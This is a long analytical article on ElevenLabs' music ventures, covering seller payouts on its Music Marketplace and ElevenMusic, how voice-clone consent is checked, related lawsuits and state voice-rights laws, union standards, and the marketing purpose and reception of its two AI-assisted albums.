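If a café bought a licence to Patrikios's instrumental for an assumed price of $30, he would earn $7.50, less any fees and taxes, and ElevenLabs would keep $22.50. ElevenLabs pays sellers through the same system it uses for its Voice Library. According to ElevenLabs' *Payouts*, that system usually pays once a week, after the balance passes a minimum that is $10 in most countries, so he couldn't collect the $7.50 yet. The seller also needs an account with the payment company Stripe and an active paid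 subscription.

| Licences sold at $30 | Buyers pay | Seller earns before fees and taxes | What that means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $7.50 | Too little for a payout in most countries |
| 2 | $60 | $15 | Enough for a first payout |
| 32 | $960 | $240 | Covers a year's subscription at an assumed $20 a month |
| 480 | $14,400 | $3,600 | Matches the earlier example of a million streams through a distributor that keeps 10% |

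A seller would therefore need 32 sales a year before making any profit, unless they already paid for the subscription for other reasons. But 480 sales may be easier to get than a million streams, since a business may pay $30 for a track that few people would choose to listen to.

Music Business Worldwide reported that sellers earn money each time a paid subscriber "remixes or licenses" a track. But according to ElevenLabs' documentation, the company pays the seller when someone buys the track, and the buyer can then remix it as often as they like, so Patrikios would still earn $7.50 if the café made 50 versions.

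The 25% is also the same whether the seller typed one line or spent a week writing. It might be acceptable for an instrumental that took ten minutes to generate, but Falvey would be giving up much more, because copyright protects her lyrics and melody. She would probably do better to license a song like that directly, at a price she sets, than to put it in the shop.

### How ElevenMusic pays

ElevenMusic pays artists when people listen to their music, rather than for licences. Their earnings depend on listener engagement, the platform's revenue and "eligibility thresholds", according to a footnote in ElevenLabs' *Introducing ElevenMusic*. The footnote gives no rate or percentage and refers readers to separate Creator Royalty Terms for the details.

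To qualify, an artist needs a Pro subscription, 11,000 lifetime streams on the platform and 50 followers, according to *You can now earn from AI music legally*, an issue of The AI Musicpreneur newsletter from the launch. ElevenMusic sponsored the issue, and the author disclosed that ElevenLabs was a partner. The company probably supplied the numbers, which makes them more likely to be right, but these ties are a reason to discount the author's enthusiasm for the model.

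Once an artist qualifies, payments depend on their share of all streams on the platform, according to The AI Musicpreneur's *ElevenMusic*. This resembles Spotify's method, and the calculation would be roughly:

*payment = money set aside for artists × (the artist's streams ÷ all streams)*

If ElevenLabs set aside $50,000 for a month with 20 million streams, an artist with 11,000 of them would get $27.50, or $2.50 per thousand. A Pro subscription costs $9.99 a month, so at that rate the artist would need about 4,000 streams a month to cover it. ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed either the sum or the number of streams, so the real rate could be far higher or lower.

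The first 11,000 streams apparently earn nothing, because payments start only after the artist qualifies. At the $4 per thousand assumed earlier for other streaming services, they would have earned $44. That is a small amount, but a new artist might take months to reach 11,000 streams on a young platform, and could have used that time to build an audience on Spotify.

A listener can change the genre or tempo of someone else's track and publish the result as a new one. ElevenLabs tells users that they can earn from remixes, but it doesn't explain in its launch post whether the original artist would get a share, such as the Danger Twins if a fan remixed their music from *Eleven Album Vol. 2*.

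That could matter a lot for the second album, because its songs have human authors and performers. "Real artists made these songs, and real singers performed the vocals," executive producer Roahn Hylton told Music Business Worldwide. Those artists have something valuable to license, and they should want a fixed share of every remix before they let fans compete with them on the same app.

Musicians should also check whether they may release an ElevenMusic track elsewhere. White, who leads growth for the app, writes that users can download their songs, take them to other services and save them straight to SoundCloud. But the October table of commercial rights doesn't list ElevenMusic Pro, which is a separate subscription from the plans it does list. Pro subscribers therefore can't use the table to find out whether they may release a song on Spotify or use it in an advertisement.

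### The $11 million went to voice creators

ElevenLabs promoted both outlets by citing the $11 million it had paid out through its Voice Library. In March 2026, Staniszewski told Music Business Worldwide that "the earning potential for musicians is just as significant". He gave no music sales figures, which is understandable because the shop had just opened. But ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have since published a figure for payments to musicians through either the Music Marketplace or ElevenMusic.

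The $11 million total for voices since payments began works out to about $1,100 for each of the 10,000 voices that ElevenLabs reported in November 2025. Some people surely earned far more, and many earned almost nothing.

Income from music would have to be split among many more items. By March, users had made nearly 14 million songs with Eleven Music, according to ElevenLabs. The same $11 million would have averaged 79 cents per song. Most of those songs will never go on sale, so the ones that do could earn more, but users can easily add to the supply.

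Someone who sells a track on the Music Marketplace earns once from each buyer, whereas the owner of a voice earns as the buyer uses it. An audiobook producer who likes a particular narrator may use the same voice for hundreds of hours.

The buyers are also ElevenLabs users, and those with a paid plan can generate their own background track in minutes. They might still pay to save time, or because they trust Patrikios's taste more than their own. They have much less reason to buy a pleasant but generic instrumental from an unknown seller.

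## How consent is checked and where it has been disputed

ElevenLabs presents all of these offers as based on permission, but an artist can give permission for three different things: making a voice clone, each use of the finished clone (such as a particular advertisement), and training a general model on recordings of many people.

ElevenLabs says that rights holders on the Iconic Marketplace agree to the clone when they join and then approve each project. Its album announcement mostly discussed ownership, and Minnelli herself ruled out cloning her voice. Staff have also said that the music model was trained only on licensed music. In these statements, ElevenLabs doesn't explain whose speech it used to train the models behind its voice clones. An artist could therefore control every use of their own clone, even though the model that runs it may have been trained on the speech of people who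 never agreed.

### Checking that the voice belongs to the customer

ElevenLabs lets customers make a basic clone from a minute or two of audio, or a more accurate "professional" clone from at least half an hour. For a professional clone, the customer has to read a short text aloud within a time limit, and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. Someone who uploaded old interviews with Art Garfunkel would have to supply that reading in his voice before the time ran out. They might be able to generate it with another company's cloning tool, but the time limit makes that harder.

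Passing the test shows that the speaker took part, but not what they agreed to. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage would probably have passed such a test. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), they took recording jobs through the freelance site Fiverr from people who turned out to work for Lovo, an AI voice company. They allege that Lovo then sold clones of their voices. The test also doesn't show who owns the uploaded recordings, and a dead performer can't take it.

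Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, found a much weaker check on basic clones in March 2025. Its investigators took existing audio of an employee and tried to clone the voice with six companies' tools. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box confirming they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar statement, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, which the investigators said was easy to get around. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called for a technical check that the speaker has agreed.

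The test used one employee's voice, so it doesn't show what would have happened with a celebrity's voice. ElevenLabs has said since 2024 that it blocks clones of some high-profile people, starting with election candidates. A working songwriter like Emily Falvey is unlikely to be among them, and anyone with a clean recording of her speaking could have ticked the same box.

Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* noted that ElevenLabs, unlike most of the others, charged for cloning. A payment record could help trace an impostor afterwards. The article also reported that ElevenLabs had partnered with Reality Defender, which makes software for detecting fake audio and video. Neither measure establishes consent before someone clones a voice.

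The tick-box has since become a legal issue for Speechify, a rival of ElevenLabs. In a July 2026 complaint, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) argued that Speechify breaks federal and state consumer protection law by relying on little more than a customer's own statement. If regulators accept that argument, any company that still uses a similar check would be open to the same claim.

### Watermarks and contract bans

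A watermark can help to show which company's model made a file, but it can't show whether the person being imitated agreed.

ElevenLabs doesn't guarantee a watermark in music, and any watermark it adds doesn't satisfy the customer's own legal duty to disclose AI use. Since 2023, it has offered a free online tool that estimates how likely it is that its software made a speech recording. Someone joining the Iconic Marketplace could ask for a watermark in every file made with their clone and a reliable way to read it.

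Eleven Music protects singers mainly through its contract, which bans users from putting artists' names in prompts and from imitating their voices. The ban on imitation also covers an artist's "identifiable characteristics", but it applies only if the result is likely to mislead people or suggest an endorsement. The October 2026 terms also bar users from entering a distinctive part of an existing song's lyrics.

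That condition leaves a gap, because a user could ask for a gentle tenor over 1960s folk guitar without naming anyone. If the result sounded like Garfunkel, the user might argue that a clear AI label prevented confusion. Garfunkel isn't a party to the user's contract, so he probably couldn't enforce it himself. He would have to ask ElevenLabs to act, or sue the user under his right of publicity.

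### The narrators' lawsuit

In August 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware. They claimed that two of its stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam", were cloned from theirs without consent or payment. Customers could use both for free, according to Law360's *Vacker et al v. ElevenLabs, Inc* (2024). Two authors and a publishing company joined the suit.

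The narrators relied partly on their rights of publicity. The plaintiffs also claimed that ElevenLabs had broken the technical locks on copyrighted works and removed information identifying the copyright owners. The plaintiffs could make these copyright claims because the narrators' voices came from audiobooks. A singer whose voice was copied from an unprotected interview might have only the publicity claim.

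*Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025), a post of 23 August on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reported that the two sides had reached a deal after mediation. It was the first settlement in any of the 48 copyright lawsuits that the blog had counted against AI companies. The case didn't end until November. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025), the lawyers' signatures are dated 5 November and the court's filing stamp is dated 6 November. ElevenLabs opened the Iconic Marketplace on 11 November.

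"With prejudice" means the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again. Each side paid its own legal costs. The settlement terms are confidential, so other artists have no figure to use when they negotiate. No court decided whether Bella and Adam were clones, and the settlement doesn't prove that they were.

### The Illinois class action

On 11 May 2026 seven Illinois residents sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Chicago, on behalf of themselves and others in the same position. The plaintiffs include the broadcaster Carol Marin, the Pulitzer-winning podcaster Yohance Lacour and the audiobook narrator Lindsey Dorcus. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ElevenLabs took recordings of their voices from other companies' platforms and used them to train its speech models.

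The plaintiffs' main claim is that ElevenLabs collected their voiceprints without first giving written notice or getting a signed release, both of which Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act requires. A voiceprint is a mathematical description of the features that identify a person's voice. The plaintiffs also claim that ElevenLabs violated their rights of publicity and state consumer protection law.

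The plaintiffs' lawyers cite the Iconic Marketplace as evidence that ElevenLabs can obtain consent, because "it does so for celebrities". This could affect the damages, which are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. But the plaintiffs still have to show that training a general model involves collecting a voiceprint. The marketplace doesn't prove this, because there ElevenLabs asks permission to generate a recognisable voice for a buyer.

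They also have to show that ElevenLabs used their recordings. The same plaintiffs' lawyers filed similar suits against eight other companies that week, including Apple, Google and Amazon. The defendants all say the plaintiffs haven't shown that the companies used their recordings, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). Apple's lawyers said that the plaintiffs had established only that their recordings were on the internet. Meisel (2026) asked all nine companies for comment for *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, and ElevenLabs didn't respond.

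MediaPost's *Voice Actors Sue Tech Companies Over AI Training* observed that the plaintiffs mostly plead the use of their voices on "information and belief", meaning they think it happened but lack direct proof. This is a serious weakness in the suits, but it is hard to see how a narrator could get proof before suing, because the companies haven't published the sources of their voice data. The plaintiffs want the court to make ElevenLabs identify those sources.

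Experts told Meisel that the cases could depend on whether the alleged voiceprints can identify anyone. A California federal court's ruling in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms* may help the plaintiffs, though the Chicago judges don't have to follow it. The court refused to decide a voiceprint claim in Meta's favour without a trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The voiceprint you didn't mean to create* concluded that companies face a risk if their voice data could identify people, even if they never use it that way.

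The complaint lists five duties under the Illinois law and seeks separate damages for each. If 1,000 people won on all five, ElevenLabs would owe $5 million for negligence or $25 million for recklessness. It would owe a class of 20,000 up to $500 million, about as much as its annual recurring revenue in May. A judge could allow only some of the claims, or none.

The plaintiffs also want ElevenLabs to destroy the models that contain their voiceprints or retrain them without the disputed data. This request matters more to artists on the marketplace because, if a court granted it, clones that run on those models might stop working or sound different. A licensor could then lose income through no fault of their own. A marketplace contract should specify what happens to the fee in that case.

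In August 2026 the nine suits were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to hear them all. No judge appears to have ruled in the ElevenLabs case by early December.

Singers have begun to make similar claims against Suno, a competitor of ElevenLabs. On 30 November, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reported that The Chicks and 15 other artists had joined Jason Isbell's suit against the company over AI voiceprints and likenesses. The judge let the case go ahead, which doesn't mean that the claims are true.

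Anyone negotiating with ElevenLabs now has reason to check whether the contract releases the company from past claims. A singer who has given hundreds of radio interviews might otherwise sign away a claim that the company trained on those recordings, in a contract that seems to cover only future advertisements.

### What state law requires

Tennessee, New York and California each protect voices in a different way.

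| State | Rules for a living person's voice | Consent after death |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | The ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a recognisable voice even if it is a simulation | Heirs control it for ten years, and for longer if they keep using it commercially |
| New York | Advertisers and other commercial users need written consent | Heirs control it for 40 years, if the person lived in New York and died after late May 2021 |
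| California | Commercial users need consent, and the courts also recognise some claims over imitations | Heirs control it for 70 years, with a specific rule for digital replicas in films and sound recordings |

Tennessee's law goes furthest in covering companies that make cloning tools. A company can be liable for offering software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. ElevenLabs could argue that most people use its software for stock voices or their own. The law also lets a record label with an exclusive contract sue on an artist's behalf, which would help a singer who can't afford a lawsuit.

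California's protection against voice imitators predates AI voice cloning. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue over a Ford commercial for which the advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to sound like her. A company that used an AI soundalike to sell cars would have trouble arguing that its case was different.

New York's older law can also cover clones. In July 2025 a federal judge let Lehrman and Sage go ahead with their publicity and contract claims against Lovo, but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. The actors may never collect anything, because Lovo filed for bankruptcy with estimated assets of $245,224, and the judge paused the case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). ElevenLabs has far more money than Lovo, but the companies that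 license voices from its marketplace may not.

California and New York also restrict what a performer can sign away. Since January 2025, a clause that lets a company use a digital replica has been unenforceable if all of these are true:

- The replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
- The contract doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonable detail.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the deal.

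An artist with a lawyer can therefore be bound by a vague clause that wouldn't bind an unrepresented artist, so the lawyer has to make sure the contract specifies the uses. The California rule is also limited to contracts for personal or professional services, so it might not cover a marketplace licence under which the artist does no work.

### Consent for the dead

The rights to a dead performer's voice usually belong to whoever received them by will, trust or sale, and otherwise to the closest relatives. The holder could be a child, a company or a charity. If relatives disagree, California lets those who hold more than half of the rights decide. For example, if a singer's three children inherited equal shares, two could license a clone over the third's objection.

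Courts usually apply the law of the place where the person lived at death. Bing Crosby lived in California and died in 1977, so his heirs should control his voice there until 2047. Albert Einstein died in New Jersey in 1955. In 2012 a federal court held that his publicity rights had lasted no more than 50 years, so ElevenLabs may not have needed permission to list his voice. England has no general right of publicity, so Laurence Olivier's estate may have less legal control over his voice there than the catalogue listing suggests.

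Most of the dead people in the catalogue never had the chance to consider voice cloning, so an estate's approval doesn't show that the performer would have agreed. Sometimes the law doesn't require the estate's approval either. A living artist can leave written instructions, for example allowing documentaries but not advertisements, and should make sure that any marketplace contract follows them.

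### The NO FAKES Act

The federal NO FAKES Act would create a national right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, McDermott reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). The bill would require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed hadn't licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

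In July, the bill was waiting for the full Senate to consider it, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (Siler, 2026). It doesn't appear to have become law since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The 2025 version limited a living adult's licence for a digital replica to ten years. A later law might keep that limit, but an artist signing now can't count on it and should negotiate an end date.

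### The union's standards

SAG-AFTRA, the main US union for screen and recording performers, has negotiated several contracts that artists can compare with an offer from ElevenLabs. Its August 2024 agreement with Narrativ is the closest to the Iconic Marketplace. Narrativ is an online service that connects advertisers with performers' voice replicas. Performers approve each advertisement and set their own price, which can't be lower than the union's minimum for a digital audio commercial. ElevenLabs offers the same kind of approval but has published no minimum price.

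The union's 2024 contract with the major record labels is more relevant to singers. It requires a label to get the artist's clear consent, explain the intended use and pay at least a minimum amount before releasing a recording that uses a replica of the artist's voice. If the album's reported soundalike tracks had come out under that contract, the singers would have known their minimum pay.

Under the union's 2023 film and television agreement, a studio that scans a performer on the job and later uses the replica generally pays for the days the performer would otherwise have worked. A manager negotiating on the marketplace could start from the same principle. If a radio advertisement would normally bring Michael Feinstein a session fee and further payments while it runs, he has little reason to accept less when his voice clone is used instead.

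The 2023 agreement also keeps a performer's consent in force after death unless the contract limits it. Under the union's 2025 video game contract, performers can suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. A singer with no union contract could ask ElevenLabs for a similar right to pause use of the clone, perhaps during a dispute over unpaid fees or misuse by a buyer.

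## What the album did for ElevenLabs

*The Eleven Album* was marketing, and it probably worked. ElevenLabs got thirteen artists to take part and about a week of press coverage at a time when many musicians were objecting to AI companies training on their work without permission. The company wanted to show that well-known artists would take part, that Eleven Music could make songs worth releasing, and that artists could use it without giving up their rights. The album is fair evidence that artists would take part, weaker evidence about the quality of the music, and very little evidence about the terms.

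ElevenLabs had reasons to want artists on its side. The Independent recalled that an Australian radio station faced a backlash in April 2025 for using the company's software to create a presenter called Thy, who had been on air for six months. By January 2026 the major labels had begun making deals with other AI music companies, but none had one with ElevenLabs. Weatherbed, in The Verge, thought ElevenLabs was appealing to artists directly to avoid missing out. The album's press contact was Dustin Blank, ElevenLabs' head of partnerships, whose team also takes applications for the Iconic Marketplace. Other artists and their managers were probably part of the intended audience.

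### The announcement's claims

ElevenLabs called the album "the first large-scale" collaboration between AI and multiple music artists with a "creator-first, rights-secure framework". NBC News reported a different claim, that it was the first major AI-generated album made with human artists' full permission.

Musicians had been making albums with AI for years. *Cowriting an Album With AI* describes how two of them, Robin and Jesse, made *Shadow Planet*. Jesse recorded sounds on a cassette, and Robin fed them into OpenAI's music model Jukebox along with scraps of lyrics. Robin sent the best of the resulting short clips back on another cassette, and Jesse built them into songs with other instruments. *Shadow Planet* was made by a single act, so it doesn't disprove a claim about many artists. A closer precedent is the 2018 album *Hello World*, on which the French songwriter Benoît Carré worked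 with several other artists, including the singer Kiesza, using software from Sony's research laboratory in Paris.

ElevenLabs could reply that neither album was "large-scale" or "rights-secure", but it didn't define either term. The best case for calling its album a first rests on "rights-secure", because OpenAI trained Jukebox on songs it had gathered from the web, whereas ElevenLabs says it licensed its training music. Outsiders can't check that claim.

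The press release also described Eleven Music as "newly unveiled", although ElevenLabs had launched it five and a half months earlier. That may be why Mashable's review, which Creative Collaboration reproduced, gave the launch date as December. ElevenLabs has since released Music v2 and v2.5, so the album is no longer a good guide to what a new subscriber would get.

The conflicting streaming totals are harder to explain. "Over 5 billion" and "over 1 billion" can both be true of the thirteen acts, but a writer would normally use the larger number if it were reliable. ElevenLabs avoided the problem in its launch post by writing "billions". If the group's total were close to 5 billion, the album page's figure for Patrick Patrikios alone would leave almost nothing for Art Garfunkel and the other eleven. Perhaps only one of the counts includes records that Patrikios produced for other people.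 Both totals count streams of the acts' earlier work, so they don't measure demand for the songs on this album.

In June 2026, ElevenLabs' album page advertised a "broad commercial license" and listed film first among the uses. But the standard terms of January and October both barred ordinary subscribers' music from films, so a musician who relied on the page could lose money.

### Who agreed to take part

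Minnelli and Garfunkel are famous well beyond the music business, and ElevenLabs deserves credit for persuading them. But several of the thirteen acts had reasons to say yes that most artists wouldn't share.

Chris Lyons's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, already owned part of ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs gave his job in the press release but didn't mention the investment. On the album page it omitted both and called him a "producer, DJ, and engineer". A 1% stake in ElevenLabs would have risen from $66 million at the autumn 2025 valuation to $110 million in February 2026, before allowing for any new shares. One song could not plausibly earn a comparable amount. Lyons may simply enjoy making music, but his participation is not an independent endorsement.

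Kai and Angelbaby are AI acts, and King Willonius was already known for an AI song, so using a music generator was not a big change for them. Minnelli and Garfunkel had licensed their voices to ElevenLabs before the album came out.

That leaves seven artists with no obvious earlier tie to the company or to AI music: Patrikios, IAMSU!, Demitri Leiros, Emily Falvey, Sunsetto, KondZilla and Michael Feinstein. They are the best evidence that ordinary professional musicians will work with ElevenLabs, but the strength of that evidence depends on what they were offered and how many others refused. Getting 13 acts to agree would be impressive if ElevenLabs had asked 20, but would mean little if it had asked 300. The company hasn't said how many it asked.

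The artists' later dealings with ElevenLabs are a better test of whether the terms suited them. Patrikios, Feinstein and Garfunkel each went on to offer something through one of the company's marketplaces, while Minnelli's voice disappeared from the catalogue. The album looks like a single job for the other nine, who have no publicly visible further deal with ElevenLabs, though some may be using Eleven Music as ordinary subscribers.

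### Whether the songs were any good

The songs reached streaming services, which is a small achievement because anyone with a distributor can put a song on Spotify. Mashable's article seems to be the only substantial review, and it is mostly hostile. The reviewer expected a Broadway-style number from Minnelli and got an "obnoxiously generic EDM song" (electronic dance music) that seemed to imitate "Barbra Streisand", a 2010 hit by Duck Sauce. The reviewer also called Kai's "Uno, Dos, Tres" "painfully derivative", but thought Leiros's instrumental could pass for human work.

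The reviewer finds AI music "soulless" in general, so some of the hostility would have applied to any album made with AI. That makes the praise for Leiros more convincing.

By January 2026, it was no longer remarkable for AI music to pass for human work. Weatherbed wrote that month that most people can't tell the difference. A generated song also didn't need a famous name to succeed. BitcoinEthereumNews's copy of the Forbes article gave the example of Breaking Rust, an AI act whose "Walk My Walk" reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. That chart counts paid downloads, but the song also had millions of Spotify streams.

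ElevenLabs had the harder task of showing that Eleven Music could give an experienced musician a result they couldn't easily get another way. To judge that, a producer would want to know how many drafts each artist discarded and how much studio work the chosen one needed, but ElevenLabs published neither. The producer would learn more by subscribing for a month and generating 20 drafts than by listening to the album.

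There also don't appear to be any published stream counts, sales figures or chart positions for the album. That doesn't prove it flopped, though ElevenLabs is usually willing to publish large numbers, such as its payments to voice creators. Spotify displays play counts for individual tracks, so anyone considering a similar offer can use them to roughly estimate the songs' audience.

### The backlash and the replies

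Mashable's reviewer thought the album felt more like an advertisement than "genuine musical expression". Weatherbed also saw it as promotion, and both were right. That needn't put an artist off, because musicians often appear in advertisements. But they normally charge for it, so an offer like this is best compared with an endorsement fee, which can be worth having even if nobody plays the song.

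Minnelli took most of the criticism from fans. She also posted her statement about "AI arrangements. Not AI vocals" on Instagram, and ReMIND Magazine's *Liza Minnelli Divides Fans With AI in Her First Song* collected some of the comments underneath. The singer Paula Abdul congratulated her, and another commenter thanked her for using her own voice. Others understood that the voice was real but objected to the AI arrangements. "But why AI when humans can be employed?" one asked. Another told her that she was not the only artist involved in making her songs.

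She didn't address that objection in her statement. Her team did hire musicians and arrangers as consultants, which partly answers it, but they may get less work consulting on a generated arrangement than they would writing and playing one. A handful of comments also can't show what most of her fans thought.

A week later she replied again, and this time she sounded hurt. BroadwayWorld's *Liza Minnelli Responds to Backlash Over AI Use in New Song* (2026) quotes her post: "You either support or troll." She said that mean remarks about her posts, book and music upset her, and that unkind people had used her choices against her all her life.

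Garfunkel and Feinstein don't appear to have replied to critics. Their best-known remarks come from the launch press release, so they wrote or approved them before the public had heard the songs. Garfunkel compared the technology to microphones and multitrack recording. The commenters under Minnelli's post would probably reject the comparison, because someone still has to play into a microphone. Feinstein chose a better precedent in George Gershwin, who he said was always interested in technology. Gershwin recorded many piano rolls, which let a player piano perform without a pianist, but the playing on those rolls was his own.

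In the press release, Garfunkel said that "the human remains at the center", but the same day his official website described the album as "created entirely through artificial intelligence" and its final recordings as "computationally generated". That description makes his statement harder to defend, contradicts Minnelli's account of her own track, and adds to the doubt about whether Garfunkel read the passage on his track. The post may only be a loose summary, but a lawyer defending someone who copied the album could cite it.

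No well-known musician seems to have attacked the album publicly. The critic named in Mashable's article was the filmmaker Justine Bateman, who compared generative AI to mashing together three great chefs' meals and moulding the result into a chicken breast. "Did you cook that?" she asked. Her argument relies on the assumption that nearly all the training material was stolen, which ElevenLabs denies for its music model.

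Minnelli had to do the explaining because her name was in the headlines. Her experience suggests some terms that would be little burden to a company. An artist could ask to approve the announcement, publish a short credit explaining which parts are human, and require the company to correct mistakes in the press.

### The money that followed

Sequoia Capital led ElevenLabs' $500 million funding round in February 2026, the month after the album's release, and Sequoia partner Andrew Reed joined the board, according to Music Business Worldwide. ICONIQ and Lyons's firm, both existing investors, increased their stakes.

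The album can't have contributed much to the $11 billion valuation. The Forbes article reported on release day that ElevenLabs could soon be worth that much. The valuation had doubled from $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion between January and autumn 2025, when the company had no celebrity album. Investors were mainly investing in a large speech business. At most, the album helped persuade them that ElevenLabs could expand into music without being sued as Suno and Udio had been.

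Investors value AI music. In June, Suno raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, about half of ElevenLabs', as Music Business Worldwide noted. ElevenLabs therefore had good reason to spend money on winning over musicians, regardless of what the songs earned.

When the Music Marketplace opened in March, Patrikios suited it better than Minnelli or Garfunkel would have, because its customers want background music and he is a producer. He is the clearest example of the album bringing ElevenLabs a partner for a later product, although the company might well have recruited him anyway. The Universal agreement followed in September, but nothing in either company's announcement suggests that the album led to it.

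### Why the second volume was so different

*Eleven Album Vol. 2* came out at the end of April, alongside the wider launch of the ElevenMusic app. Roahn Hylton, a producer who has worked with Nicki Minaj and Ariana Grande, oversaw its eight tracks. The performers, none of whom had appeared on the first volume, included Kes, an R&B singer with credits for Rihanna and Janet Jackson, and Amy Stroup of Danger Twins, whose music has appeared in more than 30 film and television productions.

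| | First volume, January 2026 | Second volume, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Thirteen, promoted through a few famous names | Seven, mostly little known to the public |
| Vocals | Human on some tracks, reportedly generated on others | Human |
| Where ElevenLabs sent listeners | Spotify and its own website | The ElevenMusic app |
| What listeners could do at launch | Listen | Listen, remix and publish the result |

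The change suggests that famous names got ElevenLabs into the news but did little to bring people to its products. Someone who played Minnelli's song on Spotify had no particular reason to open an ElevenLabs product, while a listener who wanted to remix Danger Twins had to use the app. In its launch post, ElevenLabs called the app a "fan engagement layer" and said remixing would extend the life of an artist's music.

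ElevenLabs may also have learned from the argument over Minnelli's voice. Hylton said that real singers performed the vocals, which addressed the point that had confused reporters in January. Behind-the-scenes songwriters are also more useful than Garfunkel for persuading other songwriters, because their careers are more like those of the people ElevenLabs wants to recruit.

A simpler possibility is that the albums just followed the products. ElevenLabs had no public streaming app in January, so it couldn't have built the first volume around remixing. Billboard described the April launch as a significant shift in the business, from professional clients who needed stock music to everyday fans.

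Billboard also reported that the first volume was on the app by then. The artists had released the songs through their own channels, so ElevenLabs would need permission to stream them from whoever controls them. It hasn't said whether that permission was in the original contracts or came later. It also isn't clear whether fans can remix the songs, or what Minnelli would be paid if they did.
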